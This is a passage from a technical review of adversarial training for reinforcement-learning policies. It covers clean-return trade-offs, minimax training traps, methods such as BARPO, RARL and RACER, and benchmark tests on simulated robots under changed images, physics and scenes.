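In the image experiments, adversarially trained classifiers usually made more mistakes on unmodified photographs too, and this was enough to explain why they did worse on brightened ones. For a policy, the equivalent of accuracy on unmodified photographs is clean return, the return it earns when nothing is disturbed. If adversarial training lowers clean return, the policy performs worse all the time, even if nobody ever attacks it and the lighting never changes.

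How much adversarial training lowers return in an undisturbed environment depends heavily on the method. Training only against the worst case can eliminate most of a simulated robot's return, while adding a robustness penalty to ordinary training sometimes doesn't reduce it at all.

### A game with no best robust policy

Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that when an adversary can falsify observations, an optimal robust policy may not exist. Such a policy would need to achieve at least as high a return as any other policy from every state, with each policy facing its own strongest adversary.

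A game with one move and two states, A and B, shows how this can fail. Going left earns 1 point in A and nothing in B, and going right earns 1 point in B and nothing in A. The adversary can show either state in place of the other. Let the policy go left with probability $p$ when it sees A and $q$ when it sees B. In state A, the adversary shows whichever state makes "left" less likely, and in state B, whichever makes it more likely. The returns under attack are therefore

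$$V_A = \min(p,q), \qquad V_B = 1 - \max(p,q)$$

A policy that always goes left gets 1 in A and 0 in B, and one that always goes right gets the reverse. No policy can get 1 in both, so none is best in every state.

We can still compare average returns if the game starts in each state half the time. When $p$ is at least $q$, the averages are

$$\text{clean} = \frac{1 + (p-q)}{2}, \qquad \text{attacked} = \frac{1 - (p-q)}{2}$$

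The best ordinary policy has $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, so it earns 1 undisturbed and 0 under attack. Flipping a coin earns 0.5 in both cases, and a policy with $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.2$ earns 0.8 and 0.2. The two averages always add up to 1, so in this game any gain under attack lowers the undisturbed return by the same amount, whatever the training method.

### Restricting the adversary

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) starts from a more hopeful result that several of the same researchers published in 2024. They published it with a method called CAR, apparently the one that Korkmaz tested under the name ORP. The 2024 work assumes that the adversary may show a false state only if the best action there is the same as in the true state. Under this assumption, an optimal robust policy always exists and is the same as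 the optimal policy for the undisturbed task.

The result follows almost directly from the rule. The optimal policy takes the best action for whatever state it sees. Since the false state has the same best action as the true one, the policy behaves exactly as it would without an attack and loses nothing. No other policy can do better under attack, because the adversary always has the option of leaving the observation alone. If $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy, $\pi$ any other policy, and $\nu^*$ the strongest adversary against each, then

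$$V^{\pi \circ \nu^*} \;\le\; V^{\pi} \;\le\; V^{\pi^*} \;=\; V^{\pi^* \circ \nu^*}$$

In the two-state game, the rule forbids the adversary from swapping A and B, so the adversary can do nothing. The theorem therefore excludes games of this kind rather than resolving the conflict in them.

Realistic attacks on Atari agents probably satisfy the rule in most frames, but it is less clear whether attacks on robots do. Suppose the best torque is always twice the angle at which the robot leans. Reporting an angle of 5.1 degrees when the true angle is 5.0 changes the best torque from 10.0 to 10.2, so the false report breaks the rule if the rule is read strictly. The robot experiments of Li and colleagues allow changes of 0.05 to 0.15 in each sensor value, and these limits don't guarantee that the best action stays the same. However, a slightly wrong torque may reduce the return only slightly, so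 the theorem could still hold approximately.

Even where the rule holds, the theorem describes the optimal policy, and training may not find it.

### Training only against the worst case

To see what training does find, Li and colleagues compared PPO, the ordinary algorithm, with pure minimax training, which maximises the return under the strongest adversary and has no separate term for the undisturbed return. They trained 17 policies with each method, chose the median policy based on clean and attacked returns together, and ran it for 50 episodes. The table shows each chosen policy's average clean return, with the standard deviation across episodes, and its lowest average return under six kinds of attack.

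| Robot | PPO, clean | Minimax, clean | PPO, worst attack | Minimax, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 ± 638 | 2,101 ± 588 | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 ± 22 | 2,095 ± 983 | 336 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 ± 526 | 1,412 ± 99 | -213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 ± 1,308 | 1,709 ± 564 | -3,107 | 1,648 |

Minimax training reduced the clean return by 32 per cent on Hopper, 55 on Walker2d, 72 on HalfCheetah (a simulated two-legged runner) and 68 on Ant, but the minimax policies did much better under attack. The Ant policy lost only about 4 per cent of its return under the worst attack, while the PPO policy's return fell far below zero.

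On Humanoid, the hardest of the robots, minimax training brought no such benefit. The minimax policy had a clean return of 551, against 5,227 for PPO. Under the most harmful of the four attacks tested, its return fell by just 5 per cent, to 522, while PPO's fell to 910. PPO still did better under all four attacks. A small relative loss means little when the clean return is already so low, and the impact score had the same problem.

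In Hopper, one attack raised the minimax policy's average return from 2,101 to 3,156. False observations cannot improve an optimal policy, so this 50 per cent gain is another sign that training went wrong and left the policy far from optimal for the undisturbed task.

### How training can get trapped

Li and colleagues blame the path training has to take. Training changes a network's weights in small steps that raise the objective, and can stop at a stationary point, where no small change helps. They prove that ordinary and minimax training both approach such points under smoothness assumptions, which they acknowledge may not strictly hold for neural networks.

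The strongest adversary changes where these points lie by lowering the objective slightly for robust policies and greatly for fragile ones. If every gradual route from a poor robust policy to a good one passes through fragile policies, the minimax objective has a valley between them that the ordinary objective does not.

They construct a small task in which this happens. It has two states and two actions, here called "push" and "wait", and a discount factor of 0.9.

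| True state | Action | Reward | Chance that the next state is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Push | -0.45 | 0.30 |
| 1 | Wait | -0.10 | 0.01 |
| 2 | Push | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Wait | 0.50 | 0.01 |

State 2 is the better state, and the agent has to push both to reach it from state 1 and to stay there. Pushing in state 1 gives less immediate reward than waiting, but the best policy still pushes in both states. An adversary that swaps the states the agent observes cannot hurt this policy, because the policy pushes in either state. A policy that always waits is equally immune but has a much lower return.

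Suppose training starts from a policy of always waiting. The next table shows some possible changes to that policy, with average returns over the two starting states, calculated from the rewards and probabilities above.

| Policy | Undisturbed | Under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always wait | -0.65 | -0.65 |
| Push 30% of the time on seeing state 2 | -0.55 | -1.15 |
| Push 30% of the time on seeing state 1 | -1.15 | -1.15 |
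| Push 30% of the time on seeing either | -0.93 | -0.93 |
| Always push | 1.03 | 1.03 |

Ordinary training improves the policy by pushing more often in state 2. Once the policy pushes there more than about 78 per cent of the time, pushing in state 1 also raises the return, and training can continue to the best policy. Under attack, the first of these steps lowers the return. The adversary swaps the states that the policy sees, so the policy pushes in state 1, where pushing still lowers the return, and waits in state 2, where it should push. The other two changes also lower the return. Minimax training therefore stays at always waiting, even though always pushing would be far better on the minimax objective. When Li and colleagues ran minimax training on this task from many starting policies, about a third of the runs ended at a poor stationary point.

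The task proves that such traps can exist, but not that they caused the losses on the robots. Its adversary can make either state look like the other, which is much more powerful than slightly changing a sensor reading. The robot results could also have a simpler cause. The minimax loss evaluates the policy's actions only at disturbed observations, so training never directly improves what the policy does at true observations.

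### A different adversary

Bilevel adversarially robust policy optimisation (BARPO), the remedy proposed by Li and colleagues, helps to separate these explanations. Like the adversary in SA-PPO, its adversary searches the perturbation ball for the observation that changes the policy's action probabilities the most, rather than the one that minimises the return.

SA-PPO penalises the difference between the action probabilities at the true and the disturbed observation. BARPO instead applies the ordinary PPO loss at the disturbed observation, which makes actions that turned out well more likely there.

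Suppose the policy took an action with probability 0.5 at the true observation and would take it with probability 0.3 at the disturbed one. SA-PPO's penalty pulls the two probabilities together whether the action was good or bad. BARPO raises the 0.3 if the action turned out better than expected. If it turned out worse, BARPO leaves the 0.3 unchanged, because PPO's objective gives no benefit for lowering a probability further once it has fallen by more than a set fraction, typically 20 per cent.

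The full version of BARPO also includes an ordinary PPO loss at the true observations. Li and colleagues tested both kinds of adversary with and without this loss. Each cell shows the clean return, then the return under the worst attack.

| Robot | Minimax | Minimax with ordinary loss | BARPO without ordinary loss | Full BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,699 / 1,130 | 3,675 / 1,037 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
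| Walker2d | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,287 / 3,473 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,997 / 1,085 | 3,619 / 3,337 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,388 / 1,185 | 3,647 / 2,659 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Changing only the adversary raised the clean return by 75 to 156 per cent. Both versions without the ordinary loss lack direct training on true observations, so that lack cannot explain the whole deficit. It probably explains part of it, because adding the ordinary loss to minimax training brought the clean return on HalfCheetah and Ant back to about PPO's level. But the addition did little to improve the attacked return on HalfCheetah and lowered it on Ant.

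The strongest evidence for the trapping account is that minimax training did badly at its own goal of maximising the return under the worst attack. On HalfCheetah its attacked return was 1,079, while BARPO without the ordinary loss reached 3,337. Minimax training therefore failed to find policies that did much better under attack. Those policies also had a higher clean return, so robustness alone doesn't fully explain the low clean returns from minimax training. The six attacks may not include the true worst case, but a stronger attack would probably not reverse a difference this large.

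BARPO doesn't eliminate the trade-off between clean and attacked return, because the weight on its robustness term still has to be set. On Ant, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered the clean return from 5,596 to 5,024 and raised the attacked return from 439 to 2,825. On HalfCheetah, raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the clean return by 994 and raised the attacked return by only 255. On Hopper, the lowest weight gave both the lowest clean return, 2,151, and the lowest attacked return, which suggests that chance in training also affected the results.

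BARPO takes about twice as long to train as PPO, roughly 2 hours for three of the robots and 9 hours for Ant.

### Penalties added to ordinary training

SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR each add a robustness term to the ordinary objective. Li and colleagues trained and selected policies for these methods in the same way and obtained the following returns without disturbances.

| Robot | PPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL | WocaR |
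|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 ± 638 | 3,518 ± 272 | 3,254 ± 714 | 3,629 ± 35 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 ± 22 | 4,875 ± 278 | 2,531 ± 1,089 | 4,226 ± 938 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 ± 526 | 4,780 ± 1,456 | 4,739 ± 80 | 4,723 ± 462 |
| Ant | 5,381 ± 1,308 | 5,367 ± 94 | 4,358 ± 98 | 4,069 ± 598 |

SA-PPO's clean return was 14 per cent higher than PPO's on Hopper, 5 per cent higher on Walker2d, about the same on Ant and 5 per cent lower on HalfCheetah. On Humanoid it scored 6,315 ± 12, against 5,227 ± 963 for PPO. The other two methods were less consistent. RADIAL scored 46 per cent lower than PPO on Walker2d and 19 per cent lower on Ant, and WocaR scored 24 per cent lower on Ant. For Ant, the researchers chose the penalty weights of all three methods to improve robustness, so lighter penalties might have reduced return less.

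With 50 episodes per policy, the 268-point difference between PPO and SA-PPO on HalfCheetah has a standard error of about 220, so it could easily be due to chance. The differences on Hopper and Walker2d are too large to explain that way, but each is still between one PPO network and one SA-PPO network.

Taking the median of 17 policies makes the result less likely to depend on one lucky or unlucky network. But the selection combined clean and attacked returns, so the chosen policy may not have the median clean return. The clean returns of all 17 policies would show how much the methods' returns overlap.

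A penalty on changed actions could raise the clean return by making training more stable. Li and colleagues cite Shen and colleagues, who found that a smoothness penalty improved the clean performance of two other algorithms. The penalty may also make returns less variable. On Ant, PPO and SA-PPO had nearly the same average return, but PPO's standard deviation was about 14 times larger. On HalfCheetah, however, SA-PPO varied almost three times as much as PPO.

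Zhang and colleagues' Atari results show a similar contrast between methods. In Pong, training under attack roughly halved a DQN's clean score, while SA-DDQN still played perfectly. In BankHeist, one version of SA-DDQN scored about 5 per cent less than the vanilla DQN. The Pong result matters for the brightness dispute. If the SA-DDQN policy that collapsed on slightly brighter screens was trained on Pong and played as well as theirs, it was flawless on the original screen, so a test of clean return would not have revealed the problem.

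### Adjusting the strength of the attack

BARPO changes what the adversary aims for. Another way to preserve the clean return is to limit how much damage the adversary may do in each situation. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* defines such a limit through a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For each state and action, it compares the best return possible without an attack, $Q_{\text{clean}}$, with the best return possible under the strongest attack, $Q_{\text{worst}}$. An attack is allowed only if a policy adapted to it could still achieve

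$$Q_{\text{attacked}} \;\ge\; Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,\big(Q_{\text{clean}} - Q_{\text{worst}}\big)$$

If the clean value is 100, the worst-case value is 20 and $\alpha = 0.6$, a return of at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68 must still be achievable under the attack.

In the two-state game, the strongest attack always shows the same state, so even a policy trained against it averages only 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.6$ applied to the game's average return, the attack must leave a return of at least 0.8 achievable. An adversary could then show the wrong state at most one time in five. The best policy against that adversary is still to trust the observation, so training would no longer push the policy towards flipping a coin.

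In a larger task, the permitted attack strength varies by location. The paper gives the example of a narrow bridge. If the bridge is the only way to the goal, a strong attack there would make the task impossible, so the attack must stay weak. If a detour is only slightly worse, a stronger attack near the bridge can train the policy to avoid the bridge.

The value of $\alpha$ determines when a policy should give up clean return for safety. Leaving aside a small correction, a safer option becomes preferable when

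$$\text{gain in worst-case value} \;>\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \text{loss in clean value}$$

Suppose a risky route has a clean value of 100 and a worst-case value of 20, and a safer one has values of 90 and 40. Switching to the safer route lowers the clean value by 10 and raises the worst-case value by 20. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the policy should switch, because the worst-case gain only has to exceed 15, but with $\alpha = 0.7$ the gain has to exceed about 23, so the policy should keep to the risky route. The undisturbed optimum never changes if the strongest attack would reduce every option to the same minimum value, because no option is then safer than another and the limited attack leaves their order intact.

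A deep network cannot compute these values exactly, so the method trains a second network to estimate the return at each attack strength, using a slowly updated copy of the policy in place of the optimal one. It then mostly uses strengths that are permitted according to this estimate, with occasional stronger attacks to keep the estimate accurate.

The experiments started from a trained HalfCheetah policy and continued training it under attacks on its observations, with three random seeds per setting. Policies trained at a constant attack strength did well mainly at that strength, while varying the strength at random gave broader protection. The adaptive method with $\alpha = 0.6$ did better than both at every attack strength and had a higher clean return. These results show an advantage over other forms of adversarial training on one robot, but not that the method improves on the clean return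 of the starting policy.

The timing of attacks during training may also matter. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, trained a double DQN to manage a simulated electricity network by setting its inverters, capacitors, voltage regulators and batteries once an hour. An attacker could alter the agent's voltage readings by up to 10 per cent of the nominal voltage. They trained the agent for 9,000 episodes, with no attacks in the first 1,000 and a 50 per cent chance of attack after that, because strong attacks early in training had made learning unstable. This fits the idea that a strong adversary does most harm to a policy that has not yet learned the task, although they were not testing it.

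Their comparison of attacks also shows why "strongest adversary" is ambiguous. The reward was -7.11 with accurate readings, -23.34 under a one-step gradient attack and -19.96 under PGD, which takes 20 steps. PGD lowered the network's own value estimates twice as far as the one-step attack and caused 5,437 voltage violations, compared with 3,000. But it did less damage to the reward, which also counts power losses and the cost of operating the equipment. Both attacks push the policy towards the action that the network rates lowest, which may not be the action that reduces the reward most. Training against PGD therefore may not prepare a policy for the worst case for its return.

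### Does robustness help generalisation?

Li and colleagues also suggest that enough robustness may improve generalisation, the opposite of what Korkmaz concludes. They base this on the curvature of the return as the network's weights change. In supervised learning, researchers often associate flat solutions, where small weight changes make little difference, with better performance on new data.

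For ordinary training, they derive an upper limit $c$ on the squared curvature at any stationary point where training can settle. For minimax training, the limit also depends on a quantity $r$ between 0 and 1, which grows with how sharply the return curves when the adversary changes its disturbance. Rearranging their inequality gives

$$\text{squared curvature} \;\le\; c \cdot \frac{r}{1-r}$$

When $r = 0.5$, the limit is the same as for ordinary training. It is one ninth as large when $r = 0.1$ and nine times as large when $r = 0.9$. On this account, a very robust policy should also be flat, while one that is only slightly robust might generalise worse than a vanilla policy.

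Two upper limits cannot show which policy is flatter, because either policy could be well below its limit. The theorem for minimax training also requires a very large step size, at least 2 divided by the smallest curvature in any direction. On a simple parabola with a curvature of 10, the step size must be at least 0.2. At 0.2, gradient descent moves from position 1 to -1 and then back to 1, so without noise it never gets closer to the optimum. Practical training usually settles with much smaller steps, which the theorem does not cover.

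The experiments don't fill this gap, because they tested the policies only on the robots used in training, with attacked or undisturbed sensor readings, and included no new images, physics or levels.

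## Tests by other groups under changed images, physics and levels

Li and colleagues' suggestion that robustness improves generalisation must be tested under conditions absent from training. Other groups have run such tests, mostly on simulated robots. Their results favour adversarial training more than the Atari brightness result does, but most involve changed physics and provide little evidence about changed images.

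### Images with different content

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, tested existing defences on images whose content had changed. They argue that these defences look strong mainly because the usual attacks stay inside a perturbation ball and hardly alter what an image shows. In their driving-simulator example, changing each pixel by up to 15 grey levels or rotating the picture by 3 degrees leaves the pedestrians on a crossing in place, but an image with changed content might leave them out.

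Their definition starts from the set $S^*$ of valid frames, which are those that some policy could reach by playing. A disturbed frame $\hat{s}$ changes the content if the valid frame nearest to it is not the true frame $s$:

$$\arg\min_{s' \in S^*} \|s' - \hat{s}\|_2 \;\neq\; s$$

In Pong, brightening every pixel by ten levels normally leaves the true frame as the valid frame nearest to the changed image, because no valid frame has a lighter background. Redrawing the ball 20 pixels away makes a different valid frame the nearest. Moving the whole picture up by one pixel could also count as a change of content, since the nearest valid frame may show the paddles and the ball one pixel higher. Korkmaz's natural changes may therefore include both changes of content and changes that leave the true frame nearest.

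Sun and colleagues report that their altered images broke all known defences and cut the return by more than half in various environments. The defences they discuss include the penalties behind SA-DDQN and WocaR, and newer methods that reconstruct the true frame with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. So training within a perturbation ball gives little protection once the content of the image changes.

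This result does not show that adversarial training does harm, since that would require vanilla policies to lose less on the same images. The attacker in these tests also had unusual access to the policy, its defences and the true state at every step. When an image leaves out a pedestrian, it lacks the information needed to choose the right action, and a human driver who saw only that image would also drive on. A slightly brighter screen still contains the information needed, so a policy that fails on it processes the image incorrectly.

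Sun and colleagues also examined the simple image changes that Korkmaz proposed. They found that diffusion-based defences could remove these changes or that people would notice them. The success of these defences suggests that cleaning the image before it reaches the policy might fix some of these failures without changing how the policy learns. The finding that people would notice some changes supports the doubt about whether all of Korkmaz's settings are imperceptible.

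### Training on one corruption and testing on another

Kirdwichai, Driskell-Poole and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, asked whether training on one visual corruption protects a policy against others. They simulated a four-legged robot with a depth camera, which records distance instead of colour. The robot had to cross ramps, gaps, hurdles and steps, and a run succeeded if the robot reached all eight checkpoints.

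They added random corruptions to the camera images during training. This is data augmentation, not adversarial training, because the corruptions do not depend on the policy. The experiment is still relevant to the dispute because it shows whether training a policy for one kind of change can make it worse at handling another.

"Flying pixels" set a random tenth of the pixels to random distances. Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 15 centimetres. Patchy dropout removed up to a fifth of the pixels. A simulated hanging vine covered a strip eight pixels wide in a fifth of the frames. The table shows the percentage of successful runs at these strengths for a standard convolutional network.

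| Corruption in training | No corruption | Flying pixels | Gaussian noise | Patchy dropout | Vine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 9.3 | 37.3 | 4.4 | 38.1 |
| Flying pixels | 91.1 | 87.0 | 84.0 | 13.4 | 46.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.0 | 66.3 | 86.3 | 17.3 | 41.4 |
| Patchy dropout | 77.9 | 35.6 | 72.1 | 69.2 | 41.3 |
| Vine | 88.3 | 1.9 | 25.3 | 3.5 | 83.0 |

Each trained policy was tested on three corruptions not used in its training, giving twelve combinations. Augmentation raised the success rate in nine of them, and raised the average over all twelve from 22 to 37 per cent. Most of the gain came from closely related corruptions. Flying pixels and Gaussian noise both change distances across the whole image, and training on either helped greatly with the other.

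All three declines occurred in the policy trained on vines. Its success rate was 1.9 per cent under flying pixels, compared with 9.3 per cent for the policy trained without corruption, and 25.3 per cent under Gaussian noise, compared with 37.3 per cent. The third decline, under patchy dropout, was within the margin of error. The policy may have done worse because the network learned to recognise a vine as a connected strip of very near points, and scattered near points then interfered with that recognition. Kirdwichai and colleagues did not test this explanation.

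The margins of error come from repeated tests of fixed policies, so they also do not show how much retraining the networks would change the results. The Atari comparison had the same weakness.

The harm from vine training also depended on the network. Kirdwichai and colleagues designed a network with a different image-processing part, trained it with some image features hidden, and let it ignore regions of the image that disagreed with the rest. Under flying pixels, it succeeded in 91.2 per cent of runs without any augmentation and 94.0 per cent after vine training, so vine training did not reduce success in this network. Training it on patchy dropout, however, lowered its success to 75.3 per cent.

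Putting back the standard image-processing part while keeping the rest of the design cut success under flying pixels from 91.2 to 32.2 per cent, again without augmentation. The network's design can therefore matter as much as the training data, which makes it more important to know whether the Atari policies that Korkmaz compared had the same architecture and input format.

A large image change can do less harm than a small one. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) took a model that controls a two-armed robot from camera images and trained it further on demonstrations of putting a battery into a computer mouse. By their measure, the strongest brightness change altered the images about seven times as much as the strongest blur. Yet the brightness change barely reduced the policy's performance, while blur cut it to a third of normal.

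This model learned from demonstrations without an adversary, so the result cannot show how adversarial training affects sensitivity to brightness. The model did behave similarly to Korkmaz's vanilla Atari policy, which tolerated moderate brightness shifts but failed under blur.

### Forces as a substitute for new physics

Evidence on changed physics goes back to the 2017 RARL paper, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, which uses an adversary's forces to stand in for unfamiliar physics. Suppose a part of mass $m$ becomes heavier by $\Delta m$. Under a force $F$, its acceleration $a$ satisfies

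$$(m + \Delta m)\,a = F \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m\,a = F - \Delta m\,a$$

The heavier part therefore moves exactly as the original would if a force of $\Delta m\,a$ opposed its acceleration. A policy that has learned to cope with every such force should also cope with the extra mass. Higher friction similarly acts like an extra force opposing motion where the robot touches the ground.

The argument works only if the adversary can apply the right force in the right place. Hopper's torso has a mass of about 3.5 kilograms, so raising gravity by 40 per cent adds about 14 newtons to the torso's weight alone. In later tests by Chen and colleagues, the RARL adversary could push Hopper's foot with 5 newtons. The adversary therefore cannot imitate many changes in physics, much as a perturbation ball of radius one does not contain a brightness shift of ten levels.

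Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, without an adversary. In the undisturbed environment, RARL had the higher average return on four tasks, and the two methods did equally well at balancing a pendulum. The best policy from each method gave a more mixed result:

| | Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Swimmer | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
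| Vanilla | 1,000 | 5,093 | 358 | 3,614 | 5,418 |
| RARL | 1,000 | 5,444 | 354 | 3,590 | 5,854 |

RARL's best policy was 7 per cent better on HalfCheetah and 8 per cent better on Walker2d, but about 1 per cent worse on Swimmer and Hopper. Part of RARL's higher average may come from fewer failed training runs, since Pinto and colleagues note that only a small fraction of ordinary runs produce a stable walk on hard tasks such as Walker2d. RARL did not cause the large drop in clean return that Li and colleagues found with minimax training against false observations.

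They then changed the mass of the robot's torso and the friction of the ground without retraining the policies. They report that RARL policies did significantly better across the changed masses, and that the vanilla policies' returns fell sharply when friction differed from training. When they varied both on Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL did better for most combinations. They left Swimmer out because changes in mass and friction hardly affected it.

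The comparison does not include a policy trained with random pushes, so it can show that training with pushes helps, but not that an adversary has to choose them. If random pushes helped as much, the result would be evidence for varying the training conditions more than for adversarial training.

### Why RARL is hard to train

Later researchers mostly questioned RARL's stability. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues describe two ways a strong adversary can disrupt learning.

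One problem is that the adversary keeps knocking the robot over. A robot lying on the ground earns little reward whatever it does, so the policy learns almost nothing from further pushes. On a task where a two-legged robot must run, training with an unrestricted adversary produced many states with a low torso, poor balance and almost no forward speed.

The other problem arises in soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate in its training target to avoid overestimating. If an action's true value is 8 and the networks estimate 7.5 and 8.5, the target uses 7.5, which is slightly too low. If attacks make the estimates less reliable and they move to 5 and 11, the average is still 8 but the target uses 5, so the policy learns to avoid an action that is better than estimated.

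Their method, RACER, penalises large disagreements between the two networks and makes the adversary hold back when the robot is already in danger. If $r_p$ is the policy's reward and $R(s)$ measures how close the robot is to falling, the adversary's reward is

$$r_a = -\big(r_p + R(s)\big)$$

Suppose a torso height below 1.0 counts as dangerous, and $R(s)$ is the amount by which the height falls short. At a height of 0.6, $R(s)$ is 0.4, so if the policy's reward is 0.2, the adversary receives -0.6 instead of -0.2. This reduces the adversary's gain from pushing a robot that is about to fall.

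Wu and colleagues tested the final policies by freezing each one and training a new adversary against it. On the running task, RACER, which builds on the curriculum method QARL, scored 300, compared with 258 for RARL and 254 for QARL. With five training runs per method, the 46-point difference between RACER and QARL has a standard error of about 30, so it could be due to chance. On a task where Hopper has to stand, RACER led QARL by 45 points, with a standard error of about 120. RACER had the highest average on all four tasks, which is encouraging, but none of its leads over QARL is reliable on its own.

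The results cannot show whether adversarial training helped under attack, because the vanilla SAC scores come from tests without an adversary. Training an adversary against a frozen SAC policy would have provided the missing comparison.

Their tests also show that a good score against an adversary may be a poor guide to performance under changed physics. On a task where a cart balances a pole, QARL scored 498 against the newly trained adversary. It averaged 295 when there was no adversary but the physical properties were varied over a range. If the two scores use the same scale, the policy did much worse under the changed physics than under an attack designed to make it fail.

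### Fourteen robust methods on the same tests

*RRLS* (2024) introduced standard tests to make results in robust reinforcement learning easier to compare. *RobustRLlib* currently offers the broadest shared comparison. Chen and colleagues tested its 17 robust and 6 standard methods under 273 settings in total.

The main comparison covers 14 robust and 6 standard methods under 220 settings, nearly all of which change the physics, such as gravity, body proportions, motor strength or friction. Chen and colleagues group the settings into four levels of severity. For Hopper, the mildest level multiplies gravity by 0.9 or 1.1, and the most severe by 0.6 or 1.4.

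To combine different tasks, they converted each average return $\bar{R}$ into a score:

$$S = 100 \times \frac{\bar{R} - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

For Hopper, $R_{\min}$ is a random policy's return, about -20, and $R_{\max}$ is an expert's, about 3,234, so a return of 1,607 gives a score of 50. Unlike Korkmaz's impact score, this measure uses the same reference points for every policy.

Robust methods scored higher than standard ones at every level of severity, though both groups' scores fell as the changes grew. The robust methods' average lead was 10.3 points at the mildest level and 5.1 at the most severe.

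This average is not a verdict on adversarial training. Only seven of the 14 robust methods train against a learned adversary. Domain randomisation, for instance, gives the robot slightly different physics in each training episode without trying to make the task hard. Chen and colleagues plot the scores of individual methods but give numerical gains only for groups. For each group they compared its members with the standard algorithms they were built on. The number of methods in each comparison indicates which ones it includes:

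| Methods compared with their own standard algorithm | Average gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ATLA, ATLA-SA and RSC, a method without an adversary | 5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 |
| RARL and domain randomisation | 6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 |
| ATLA for learning from recorded data | 3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 |

The last row gives the clearest evidence for an adversarial method because it tests only one. This version of ATLA learns from a fixed set of recorded moves, using the same standard algorithm and number of updates as the policy it was compared with. Its adversary altered what the policy observed, but the tests mostly changed the physics. The gain of 3.8 points therefore suggests that protection against false observations can carry over to a different kind of change, though the gain is small and its interval comes close to zero.

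ATLA-SA is ATLA with a memory network and an SA-PPO penalty. The gain for the ATLA and ATLA-SA group partly reflects longer training, since both methods trained for about 5 million steps and the PPO policy trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept these numbers because the original ATLA experiments used them, but the comparison is still unfair. They also show that PPO continues to improve between 1 and 2 million steps, so training it for 5 million steps might close some of the gap.

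RARL could have contributed a lot or nothing to the average gain of 6.6 points. The average would be the same whether RARL and domain randomisation each gained 6.6 points or domain randomisation gained 13.2 and RARL gained nothing. RARL and PPO trained for the same 2 million steps, so comparing their separate scores would be fair.

RARL also needed careful tuning. In a car-racing task, one version gave the adversary a warm-up period of 300,000 steps and a 50 per cent chance of applying no force. Chen and colleagues do not explain these settings, but they fit other evidence that an adversary at full strength can prevent learning.

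### Intended and actual strengths

Further tests on Hopper compared how well the methods handled different sources of disturbance. Among the methods that learn by interacting with the simulator, ATLA-SA did best when the disturbance affected observations, which its adversary attacks in training. It also did best with disturbed actions, even though it had not trained against them. Domain randomisation with SAC did best under changed physics and delayed actions.

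RARL did not perform best under changed physics, even though its adversary pushes the robot. Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's intended target does not reliably predict where it performs best.

There are two explanations for domain randomisation's lead that do not depend on how policies acquire robustness in general. First, its training varied gravity, body proportions and motor strength by up to 10 per cent in either direction, so it included milder versions of some of the physics tests, such as those that changed motor strength. Second, it used SAC, while RARL used PPO or TRPO. SAC-type methods generally scored higher than PPO-type methods on the walking and running tasks, even without any robustness training. A fairer test would use the same algorithm for both methods and a physical change that neither had met in training.

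ATLA-SA was the strongest overall of the methods that learn by interaction, but it struggled when several disturbances occurred together. In one test on Hopper, Chen and colleagues combined changes in friction, mass and motor strength with pushes, noisy motors and delays of 8 to 16 milliseconds. ATLA-SA's score fell below half of its normal level. The physical changes did the most damage, but delay alone reduced the score by about two thirds, because a hopping robot that reacts late falls over and resistance to false observations does not make it react sooner.

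The main comparison provides little evidence about brightness or other image changes. Only one of its tasks, car racing, uses a screen image as input. In that task, the ATLA adversary could change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels during training, eight times the radius used for SA-DDQN. But the tests changed the car's body, engine and tyre grip, not the image. Brightening the screen for these ATLA and PPO policies would be a simple test of Korkmaz's claim on another algorithm and another game.

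### New scenes, levels and real robots

A policy can also fail when the image is clean and the physics is unchanged but the scene contains something new. Kirdwichai and colleagues placed a tall pillar on each side of the hurdles in their course. The pillars did not hide the hurdles or change the best route. In trials on a real robot, two earlier policies cleared the plain hurdles in 5 of 5 and 4 of 5 attempts, but both failed all five attempts with the pillars present. The policies steered the robot away from the route and often into the pillars.

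The policy from *REDACT* succeeded in all five attempts with pillars. In simulation, where the hurdles and pillars could be higher, it succeeded 63.8 per cent of the time, compared with 5.1 per cent for the same design trained without hiding image features. Learning to act on partial information seems to have kept the policy from depending on everything in view. None of these policies trained against an adversary, so the result shows another way to improve generalisation but not whether adversarial training would do the same.

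In a simulated task where a robot arm pushes an object, Chen and colleagues moved the goal by 25 centimetres. The two robust policies they tested, including ATLA-SA, lost about a quarter of their normal score. Moving the goal is more like a new game level than changing gravity is, but the test included no vanilla policy for comparison.

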